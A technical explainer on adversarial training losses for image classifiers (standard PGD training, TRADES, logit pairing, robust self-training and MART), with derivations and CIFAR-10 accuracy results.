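# Adversarial training losses beyond cross-entropy: what labels and signals TRADES, MART, ARD and RSLAD use

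## What does standard adversarial training optimise, and what does it cost in clean accuracy?

Adversarial training is a method for making an image classifier harder to fool. If a classifier has learned only from unaltered photographs, someone who knows its weights can make it name the wrong class by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training trains the classifier on such altered photographs. At every step, an attack changes the images to raise the network's error, and training then updates the weights to lower the error on the changed images.

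The standard version measures error against the correct class with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. TRADES, MART, ARD and RSLAD, four methods published between 2019 and 2021, keep this loop and change the loss. TRADES and MART add the network's own prediction on the unaltered image as a target. ARD and RSLAD use the prediction of a teacher, a second network already trained adversarially.

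### Adversarial examples and the ε-ball

Write x for an image, as a list of pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and y for its correct class. An adversarial example is an image x' that lies very close to x and that the network assigns to some class other than y. Most of this literature measures closeness by the largest change to any single pixel value. All images within distance ε of x make up the ε-ball:

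B(x) = { x' : |x'_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }

On CIFAR images the usual choice is ε = 8/255, which some papers round to 0.031. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attack may change each value by at most 8. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as airplane and cat; CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. Each image has 3,072 colour values, and the attack may change all of them at once. The ball is a convenient approximation of the set of images that look the same to a person. It leaves out rotations, for instance, so robustness inside the ball doesn't imply robustness to them.

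### The min-max problem and one training step

For each class k the network outputs a number z_k, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A hard label is the dataset's class written in the same form, with probability 1 on class y and 0 everywhere else. The cross-entropy between a target distribution t and a prediction p is

CE(t, p) = −Σ_k t_k log p_k

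With a hard label, the sum reduces to −log p_y. This loss is about 0.1 when the network assigns 90% probability to the correct class and about 2.3 when it assigns 10%. Natural training, which uses no attack, minimises the average of this loss over the clean images.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each clean image by the worst point in its ball. With θ for the weights and f(x') for the predicted probabilities, the problem is

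min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x' in B(x) of CE(y, f(x')) ]

The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside is the training. This formulation is appealing because a small inner maximum guarantees robustness on an image. If the maximum is below log 2, about 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half the probability everywhere in the ball, so no allowed perturbation can make the model misclassify the image.

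The guarantee needs the true maximum, and deciding exactly whether any point in the ball fools a network is NP-hard, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, recall. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point x' in the ball around x.
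2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixel values, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts.
3. Pull any value that has left the ball back to its edge. This is the projection.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
5. Hold the resulting x' fixed, compute the gradient of the loss at x' with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

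The repeated gradient computations make adversarial training slow. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) write that it typically takes more than ten times as long as natural training.

The update in step 5 ignores the fact that x' depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth enough functions by showing that the gradient taken at the maximiser gives a valid descent direction for the maximum. Mądry and colleagues concede that the theorem's conditions fail here, since the networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. They rely instead on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single test images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers.

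That is good evidence that gradient attacks on the cross-entropy find points with about equally high loss, but they could still miss points with higher loss. PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and training minimises that bound, so the result depends on how good the attack is. For example, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves the full ε in a single step. Mądry and colleagues found that at ε = 8/255, a network trained on FGSM examples overfits to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and has no robustness against PGD.

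### The slots of a loss

Nothing forces the attack and the weight update to use the same loss. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, the paper behind RSLAD, separate the two when they compare methods. Splitting the outer loss once more, by the image it looks at, gives a general template:

x' = the point in B(x) that maximises the inner loss

outer loss = a · (clean term, on f(x)) + b · (adversarial term, on f(x'))

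Each method specifies an inner loss, two terms and the weights a and b. The inner loss and both terms each compare a prediction with a target, so the method also specifies those targets.

| Training | Inner loss | Clean term | Adversarial term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | none | CE(y, f(x)) | none |
| Mixed | CE(y, f(x')) | CE(y, f(x)) | CE(y, f(x')) |
| Standard adversarial | CE(y, f(x')) | none | CE(y, f(x')) |

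The mixed row describes the older method. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) trained on clean and FGSM images together, and one network's error fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on FGSM images and from 0.94% to 0.84% on clean images. These results involve only FGSM, a weak one-step attack, so they provide little evidence about PGD. Standard adversarial training drops the clean term and puts the hard label in both remaining slots.

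Standard adversarial training uses the same loss for the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation, as the Danskin argument requires. A method that attacks with one loss and trains on another may still work well, but the Danskin argument doesn't justify it, even informally.

### Soft labels, KL divergence and distillation

A hard label treats all wrong classes alike, but a trained network gives each wrong class some probability, and the relative sizes of these probabilities carry information. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good model has a small chance of mistaking for a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of mistaking for a carrot. A target that spreads probability over several classes is a soft label. Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to match the soft labels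 produced by another, the teacher.

Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, and it made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on hard labels without regularisation, but only 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft labels.

Papers on distillation usually write the loss with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

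KL(t ‖ p) = Σ_k t_k log(t_k / p_k)

Here t is the target and p the prediction, though papers differ in which they print first. Splitting the logarithm shows how KL relates to cross-entropy:

KL(t ‖ p) = −Σ_k t_k log p_k + Σ_k t_k log t_k = CE(t, p) − H(t)

H(t) = −Σ_k t_k log t_k is the entropy of the target. If the target comes from a fixed teacher, H(t) does not depend on the student's weights, so training cannot change it. For a target of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a prediction of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the cross-entropy is 0.887, the entropy is 0.802 and the KL divergence is 0.085. The two losses produce different training curves, but both have the gradient p_k − t_k with respect to each logit, here (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). Melis and colleagues prove the same equivalence for a student that receives x' and a teacher that receives x. For a hard label, the entropy is zero, so the two losses are equal.

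So switching from cross-entropy to KL doesn't affect training by itself when the target is fixed; any effect comes from changing the target. The exception is when the target comes from the network being trained, as in TRADES and MART. The target's entropy H(t) then changes with the weights, so the two losses no longer differ by a constant.

Distillation often adds a temperature τ, which divides the logits before the softmax. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) at τ = 1 and (0.42, 0.33, 0.25) at τ = 4. Hinton and colleagues introduced it because a confident teacher hides its information in minute numbers. One handwritten 2 may get probability 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and values that small barely touch the cross-entropy. The basic distillation loss, with T for the teacher, S for the student and a superscript for the temperature, is

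(1 − α) · CE(y, S(x)) + α · τ² · KL(T^τ(x) ‖ S^τ(x))

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the hard label and the teacher. The factor τ² compensates for the soft term's gradients shrinking roughly as 1/τ². Without it, changing the temperature would also shift that balance.

At τ = 1, the sum of the two terms equals, up to a constant, the cross-entropy to the single blended target (1 − α)·y + α·T(x), because cross-entropy is linear in its target. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) makes this observation and adds that label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to all classes equally, amounts to distillation from a teacher that always outputs the uniform distribution. The terms combine this way only when both use the same prediction, which is not the case if one uses the clean image and the other the adversarial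 one.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy, which some papers call natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack of bounded size. The measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the measurement can be higher than the true value but not lower.

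Robust accuracy is usually measured with 20-step PGD, which can greatly overestimate it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace this to two causes. The first is PGD's fixed step size, which doesn't suit every network. The second is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the image goes to zero as p_y approaches 1, leaving the attack without a direction when the network is very confident. Multiplying all logits by a large constant produces that confidence without changing any decision, so a network can look robust merely because its logits are large.

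Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, which adapts its own step size.
- Auto-PGD on a ratio of logit differences, which rescaling cannot affect. This version aims at specific wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four attacks. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% against them in that order, and 44.04% against the ensemble, because different attacks break different images. Another network in the survey scores 79.67% against the first attack and 40.22% against all four. For 48 of 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure, and for 13 the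 difference was more than ten points. A PGD figure on its own therefore deserves some suspicion, especially when the defence is new.

Results depend on the network as much as on the attack. The RSLAD experiments use two small image classifiers as students, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, the second of which was designed for phones. The teachers are WideResNets, which have many more channels per layer. WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers at ten times the basic width and is about 4.5 times the size of ResNet-18. WideResNet-70-16 is larger still.

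### The cost on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues report that the network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031, and later papers often start from these two numbers. A naturally trained WideResNet-34-10 reaches 95.29% clean accuracy. Adversarial training thus lowers clean accuracy by about eight points, raising the error rate on unperturbed images from under 5% to nearly 13%. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the method, they got 85.49%, so the drop may be closer to ten points. These results date from 2018 and 2019, and newer methods have raised robust accuracy.

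Adversarial training gives up the eight points of clean accuracy to gain robustness, which natural training does not provide. Zi and colleagues report that a naturally trained ResNet-18 has 94.65% clean accuracy and 0.0% accuracy under PGD.

The loss in clean accuracy depends on the task. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues measured 99.50% for a naturally trained network and 99.36% for an adversarially trained one, and they suspect that the digits are easier to classify. The loss also depends on the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some predicted a single class for every image, although the same networks learned accurate classifiers by natural training. This is the practical reason for using a large robust teacher to train a small student.

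Minimising the standard loss also limits the loss on the clean image x, because x lies in its own ε-ball and the worst-case loss is therefore never smaller than the clean loss. But the formula has no weight that sets the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The only adjustable parameter is ε, and changing it also changes the attack the network is meant to withstand.

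## How does TRADES balance clean accuracy against robustness?

TRADES has a weight for balancing clean accuracy against robustness, which standard adversarial training lacks. Zhang and colleagues split the error under attack into two parts, bound each part by a loss that gradient descent can minimise, and then weight one loss against the other.

### Natural error plus boundary error

The derivation covers two classes, −1 and +1. The network gives each image a score s(x), and the sign of the score is the predicted class. The natural error R_nat is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. The robust error R_rob is the share of images whose ε-ball contains at least one point that the network misclassifies. Since x belongs to its own ball, every natural error is also a robust error. The rest is the boundary error R_bdy: the share of images that the network classifies correctly,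 but whose ball reaches across the decision boundary. So

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

This identity holds exactly for any number of classes. The boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. Under 20-step PGD, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.70% and a boundary error of 40.26%, so most of its failures under attack are on images that it classifies correctly without the attack.

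Zhang and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that the two errors can conflict. In it, x is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into segments of length ε, and the true class alternates between −1 and +1 from one segment to the next. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, predicts the right class everywhere. But every point lies within ε of a neighbouring segment, so an attacker can flip every prediction. A classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong on half the points, but it has no decision boundary, so an attacker cannot change its predictions.

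| | Bayes classifier | Constant classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |

The trade-off in this example depends on a perturbation of size ε changing the true class. Changing each colour value in a photograph by 8/255 doesn't turn a cat into a dog. The example therefore shows that a trade-off can be inherent in a problem, but not whether the trade-off on CIFAR-10 is inherent.

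### What Theorem 3.1 proves

Both errors count mistakes, so they have no useful gradient. The usual remedy is to replace them with a surrogate loss φ(m), a smoother function of the margin m = s(x)·y that is large when the score s(x) has the wrong sign. Examples are the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) and the logistic loss log₂(1 + exp(−m)). The theory requires φ to be classification-calibrated, which means that whenever one class is more likely than the other, a score that favors the less likely class must have a strictly higher expected loss than the best score.

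Write R_φ(s) for the average of φ(s(x)·y), and put a star on the lowest value that any score function can reach. Theorem 3.1 is then

R_rob(s) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(s) − R*_φ ) + average over x of [ max over x' in B(x) of φ( s(x)·s(x') / λ ) ]

The robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error by at most the sum of two terms. The first is the clean loss's excess over its minimum, converted into excess error by the function ψ⁻¹, which depends on φ. The second is large when some x' in the ball gets a score of the opposite sign to x's score. The bound holds for every data distribution, measurable score function and λ > 0, as long as φ is non-negative and φ(0) is at least 1.

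The proof uses a standard result on calibrated losses to bound the excess natural error by the first term. For the boundary error, Zhang and colleagues first drop the condition that the network classifies x correctly, which can only make the quantity larger. This leaves the probability that some x' in the ball has a score of the opposite sign to that of x. When such an x' exists, s(x)·s(x')/λ is negative and φ is at least 1, so the average of φ is at least as large as this probability.

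Dropping the condition that the clean image is correctly classified also removes the label y, which appears nowhere else in the boundary error. The second term of the TRADES loss is label-free because the proof uses a looser bound. The term therefore also penalises unstable predictions on misclassified images, where stability doesn't reduce the robust error.

Theorem 3.2 shows that the bound is tight in the worst case. If φ goes to zero for large margins, then for any excess error between 0 and 1 there are a distribution, a score function and a λ that make the two sides nearly equal. The proof uses two points and a score function that picks the less likely class at both. The score never changes sign, so the second term goes to zero as λ does, leaving only the first term. This rules out a uniformly better bound, but it is not evidence that the second term is tight for image classifiers.

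Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on MNIST, with networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 3 at ε = 0.1. For four values of λ, the right side exceeded the left by 0.0059 to 0.0068, which they took as confirmation that the bound is tight. The gap is small in absolute terms, but the networks had about 99.4% robust accuracy, so the left side was itself only about 0.006 and the bound was roughly twice as large.

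Several changes separate the theorem from the loss that people train with:

- Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and rely on λ to make up for it. With the hinge loss this changes nothing, because ψ is the identity. With the logistic loss, an excess loss of 0.01 is compatible with an excess error of about 0.12, so the conversion is far from a formality.
- In the theorem, λ divides the product of scores inside φ. In the multi-class loss, it divides the whole second term.
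- With more than two classes, a product of two scores no longer measures agreement, and a divergence between two probability distributions takes its place. No theorem in the paper bounds the robust error in this case.
- PGD can miss the maximum over the ball, so a computed value of the second term may be too small to bound anything.

So the theorem explains where the two terms come from, and the case for TRADES on CIFAR-10 has to rest on experiments.

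### The loss as implemented

With f(x) again for the vector of predicted probabilities and β = 1/λ, the multi-class method is

x' = the point in B(x) that maximises KL(f(x) ‖ f(x'))

outer loss = CE(y, f(x)) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x'))

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) note in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the TRADES paper prints the KL term with f(x') as the target, while its published code uses the order above. The TRADES paper also refers to both terms of the loss as cross-entropy. Replacing KL with cross-entropy in the second term would add β times the entropy of the clean prediction to the loss, which would push the network towards confident clean predictions. The attack would stay the same, because the entropy of f(x) doesn't depend on x'.

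TRADES uses the hard label only for the clean image x. For the adversarial image x', the target is the network's current prediction for x, which makes TRADES a form of self-distillation. Suppose the network gives a clean photograph of a cat a probability of 0.6 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Standard adversarial training would push the prediction for x' towards probability 1 for cat, but the KL term in TRADES is already zero if x' gets the same probabilities as x.

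The target, the clean prediction f(x), also changes during training. The weight update differentiates through both f(x) and f(x'), so the KL term can fall because either prediction moves towards the other. A flatter clean prediction is easier to keep stable, but the cross-entropy term counteracts this flattening. Without the cross-entropy term, a network that gives the same output for every image would minimise the loss, like the constant classifier in the one-dimensional example. A large β shifts the balance towards such a network.

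The attack doesn't use the label either. It maximises the difference between f(x') and f(x), whether or not f(x) is right. If the network classifies a dog as a cat, the attack moves the prediction away from cat, possibly towards dog, and the weight update then pulls it back towards cat. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) puts the label back into the attack by maximising CE(y, f(x')) + KL(f(x) ‖ f(x')), which favours both misclassification and a change in the predicted distribution.

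One training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Compute f(x) for the clean image.
2. Set x' to x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001.
3. Take ten PGD steps of size 0.007 that raise KL(f(x) ‖ f(x')), projecting back into the ball of ε = 0.031 after each.
4. Update the weights on the outer loss, with x' held fixed.

The noise in step 2 is necessary because the gradient of the KL term is zero at the clean image x. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero at x' = x, so x is a global minimum of the function the attack maximises. Without the noise, PGD would stay at x, the KL term would remain zero, and the method would reduce to natural training. Near x the divergence grows with the square of the displacement, so even tiny noise gives a small non-zero gradient, which is enough because PGD uses only its sign. The attack in standard adversarial training doesn't have this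 problem, since the cross-entropy to a hard label generally has a non-zero gradient at x.

### The effect of β on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with ten values of β and tested them with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031. The boundary error in the last column is the difference between the two accuracies.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Boundary error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
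| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

Raising β lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy throughout, as the derivation predicts, but the robust accuracy gained per point of clean accuracy lost shrinks steadily. Going from β = 0.1 to β = 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 6.0. The last step, from 4 to 5, lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.4, which is hardly more than the spread of ±0.33 that the paper gives for robust accuracy at β = 5. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only 0.25 points and raises robust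 accuracy by 4.6.

For the main comparison Zhang and colleagues used the larger WideResNet-34-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

At β = 1, TRADES is ahead on both measures. At β = 6, its clean accuracy is 2.4 points lower and its robust accuracy is 9.6 points higher. The loss of clean accuracy is smaller when TRADES is compared with the standard network that Zhang and colleagues retrained, which reached 85.49% clean and 47.66% robust accuracy. β = 6 became the usual setting on CIFAR-10, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses it for its TRADES baseline.

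Two other results in the paper help show where the gain comes from. A network trained on PGD images with the hard label in the adversarial term, and otherwise the same setup, reached 85.25% clean accuracy and 45.89% robust accuracy, both lower than TRADES at β = 1. This supports using the network's own prediction as the target, but the attack also differs, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. An older method also trains for similar predictions on x and x' but makes x' with random noise. It kept 94.64% clean accuracy but had 0.15% robust accuracy, so consistency under random noise is evidently not enough, and x' has to come from an attack.

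The network's 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD falls only to 56.43% with 1,000 steps, so the shorter attack was not stopping too early. The same network scores 61.38% under DeepFool and more than 81% under two other attacks, but only the lowest figure is informative. AutoAttack is a stricter test than more steps of the same PGD.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Before TRADES, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) tied the prediction on x' to the prediction on x. The method trains on clean and adversarial images together, with the hard label for both, and adds a penalty on the squared distance between the two sets of logits. Kannan et al. argued that ordinary adversarial training gives the network no information that x' is closer to x than to any other image of the same class.

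| Training | Inner loss | Clean term | Adversarial term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit pairing | CE(y, f(x')) | CE(y, f(x)) | CE(y, f(x')) + weight · ‖z(x) − z(x')‖² |
| TRADES | KL(f(x) ‖ f(x')) | CE(y, f(x)) | β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x')) |

Logit pairing uses the hard label in all three slots, while TRADES uses it in one. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the squared distance in logit pairing but not the KL divergence in TRADES, because the probabilities stay the same. A network can also reduce the squared distance by shrinking all its logits toward zero.

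Zhang and colleagues stress a third difference, that the logit penalty has no theoretical guarantee. Their guarantee for TRADES covers only two classes, so on CIFAR-10, which has ten, the difference is more in motivation than in proven results.

Logit pairing's reported gains were uneven. Under PGD, robust accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, rose from 44.4% to 46.9%. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset of photographs, accuracy under the worst of a set of attacks rose from 3.9% to 27.9%. Those attacks aimed at specific wrong classes and took at most ten steps. Kannan and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that pairing the logits of random clean images, usually of different classes, gave high robustness on MNIST and SVHN. It's hard to see how that would teach a network to ignore perturbations, and they suspected the penalty worked by keeping the logits small. Smaller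 logits can also make an attack fail without making the network robust. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, from later in 2018, raised this objection to logit pairing.

### Unlabelled images and robust self-training

The KL term in TRADES contains no label, so it can be averaged over unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues point this out but don't test it. Carmon and colleagues had a more general reason to expect unlabelled images to help. Robustness means that predictions are stable around natural images, and that stability doesn't require knowing the class.

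Suppose there are two classes, each a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, and n₀ labelled examples are enough for fair clean accuracy. A learner then needs about ε²√(d/n₀) times as many examples to reach any non-trivial robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues prove that the additional examples can all be unlabelled, which saves many labels in high dimensions, where that factor is large.

Their method for neural networks, robust self-training, has three steps:

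1. Train a network naturally on the labelled images.
2. Use it to assign a class, the pseudo-label, to every unlabelled image.
3. Train a new network with the TRADES loss on both sets, treating the pseudo-labels as labels.

The first network isn't robust and doesn't need to be, because it only labels clean images. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. The resulting network reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy under the strongest attack tested at ε = 8/255, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the original TRADES network. On SVHN, adding 531,000 training images with their labels removed still raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

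The images have to resemble the original data, and having many of them helps. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) selected images from the same collection by how confidently a CIFAR-10 classifier recognised them. Going from 200,000 to 500,000 such images raised robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 by 1.83 points.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) address the other half of the result, the gain in clean accuracy. If robustness and accuracy were fundamentally opposed, as in the one-dimensional example, more images should not improve both. They argue that the two do not inherently conflict, because people classify these photographs accurately without noticing the perturbations, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists. They attribute the loss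 of clean accuracy to finite data. In their experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10, the gap in clean error between adversarial and natural training shrank as the training set grew.

Correctly labelled extra data can increase test error, even in a small linear model. Suppose a model has three weights whose true values are 1, 0 and some number c, and a single training example that determines only the third weight. Training selects the smallest weights that fit, so it sets the first two to 0, which happens to be correct for the second. Adding an example with features (1, 1, 0) and its correct target, 1, changes both weights to 1/2. The error on the first weight falls from 1 to 1/2, but the error on the second rises from 0 to 1/2. If the second feature has nine times the variance of the first in the test data, the squared test error rises from 1 to 2.5. Adversarial examples can have the same effect,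 because even with correct labels they can move the solution away from the values that matter more for test error.

Robust self-training counters this by pulling the robust model towards the natural model's predictions on unlabelled inputs, which show how the data vary. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the trade-off for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data. The resulting model's clean error is no higher than the natural model's, and its robust error equals its clean error.

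The tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness shrinks on CIFAR-10. The figures below are for PGD at ε = 8/255. The paper describes the attack as 20 steps in one place and 40 steps with five restarts in another. The table uses the original 84.9% for TRADES's clean accuracy, not the 84.0% that Raghunathan and colleagues report.

| Training | Extra unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
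| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Natural self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Consistency term only | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training, standard adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The "consistency term only" row is the most direct test of the label-free term. This variant uses the unlabelled images to make predictions stable, without pseudo-labels. Compared with TRADES on labelled images alone, it gains 1.1 points of robust accuracy and loses 1.7 points of clean accuracy. Nearly all the benefit of the extra images therefore depends on also giving them a target class, even one guessed by another network.

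For small perturbations, robust self-training removes the loss of clean accuracy. At ε = 2/255, with a smaller network, clean accuracy was 94.63% with natural training, 92.69% with adversarial training and 95.15% with robust self-training. This comparison somewhat favours robust self-training, since only that network had the 500,000 extra unlabelled images. At ε = 8/255, TRADES has 10.3 points lower clean accuracy than natural training when neither uses the extra images, and 6.7 points lower than natural self-training when both do. The extra images removed about a third of the gap, and Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough of them would remove the rest.

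## Why does MART treat misclassified examples differently?

TRADES penalises unstable predictions equally on all images, whether the network classifies them correctly or not. MART, short for misclassification aware adversarial training, puts most of that penalty on the images the network gets wrong. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) point out that an adversarial example is normally defined as an altered version of an image the network classifies correctly. A misclassified image is already an error before any attack, yet standard adversarial training perturbs it and trains on it like any other. They wanted to know whether correctly classified and misclassified images matter equally for robustness.

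### The misclassified-subset experiment

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, using ten PGD steps at ε = 8/255. The network correctly classified 87% of the clean training images. They used the other 13%, about 6,500 images, as the misclassified subset and selected an equal number of correctly classified images for comparison. They then retrained the network several times, each time changing how training handled one subset and leaving all other images as before. After each run, they measured robust accuracy on the test set with 20-step PGD.

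| Change to one subset | Misclassified subset | Correctly classified subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the images unperturbed | Robust accuracy drops drastically | Drops slightly |
| Attack with one-step FGSM instead of PGD | Barely changes | Tends to drop |
| Add a KL term to the outer loss | Rises significantly | Rises less |

The KL term is the one from TRADES. Wang and colleagues conclude that for misclassified images the outer loss matters much more than the strength of the attack, as long as there is some attack. They report only training curves of robust accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to clean accuracy. This omission matters for the unperturbed images, where one would expect clean accuracy to improve.

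### Misclassified, or just hard?

The images a network gets wrong are also mostly the hardest ones in the training set. The comparison subset came from the other 87%, most of which are presumably easy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being misclassified from the effect of being hard. A better test would compare images the network barely gets wrong with images it barely gets right.

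In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure an image's difficulty by how often the network misclassifies it during training. When they removed the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of the training set, before adversarial training with PGD, robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 53.36% and clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

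Removing an image is different from leaving it unperturbed, so this result need not contradict the drastic drop that Wang and colleagues saw. An unperturbed hard image still has a large clean loss, which trains the network to use whatever features fit its label, including features that an attack can easily change. An unperturbed easy image has a loss near zero and hardly affects the weights. This difference would explain the drop even if misclassification played no special role. Wang and colleagues never removed misclassified images, though they read their result as evidence that doing so would hurt robustness.

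Other results from Lee and colleagues fit this explanation. A network trained adversarially on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 19.92% clean accuracy and 8.68% robust accuracy, the latter below the 10% expected from guessing. Natural training on the same images gave 77.60% clean accuracy. In another test, an adversarially trained network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when they were in the training set, and 0% when they were left out. The network evidently memorises these images and learns little from them that applies to others.

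Lee and colleagues also prove that, in a linear two-class model, an attack can widen the difference in gradient size between an image near the decision boundary and one far from it. Suppose two correctly classified images have scores of 1 and 4, and the attack lowers each score by 1. The size of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the score equals the probability given to the wrong class. It rises from 0.27 to 0.50 for the first image but only from 0.02 to 0.05 for the second, and neither image needs to be misclassified for the difference to widen.

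A baseline in Wang and colleagues' comparison also casts some doubt on the special role of misclassification. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) perturbs only the images that the network currently classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10 it still had slightly higher robust accuracy than standard adversarial training under 20-step PGD, 48.33% against 47.55%. But MMA also adjusts the size of the perturbation for each of these images, which may compensate for the harm of leaving misclassified images unperturbed, so the comparison doesn't isolate that harm.

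The finding about the KL term is better supported. Lee and colleagues found that smoothing the labels of hard images raised robust accuracy about as much as removing those images, and reduced clean accuracy only marginally. Both results suggest that a one-hot label alone is a poor target for hard images under attack. Neither result depends on a sharp division between correct and incorrect predictions, and the MART loss doesn't make one.

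### From the 0-1 risk to the loss

Write h(x) for the class to which the network gives the highest probability, and 1[…] for an indicator, which equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The robust error is the average of 1[h(x') ≠ y]. Wang and colleagues keep this quantity for correctly classified images. For misclassified images they add a second indicator, which equals 1 when the attack changes the predicted class. Over the whole training set this gives

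risk = average of ( 1[h(x') ≠ y] + 1[h(x) ≠ h(x')] · 1[h(x) ≠ y] )

The last indicator restricts the added penalty to misclassified images. On a correctly classified image, h(x) = y, so the penalty would only repeat the first indicator.

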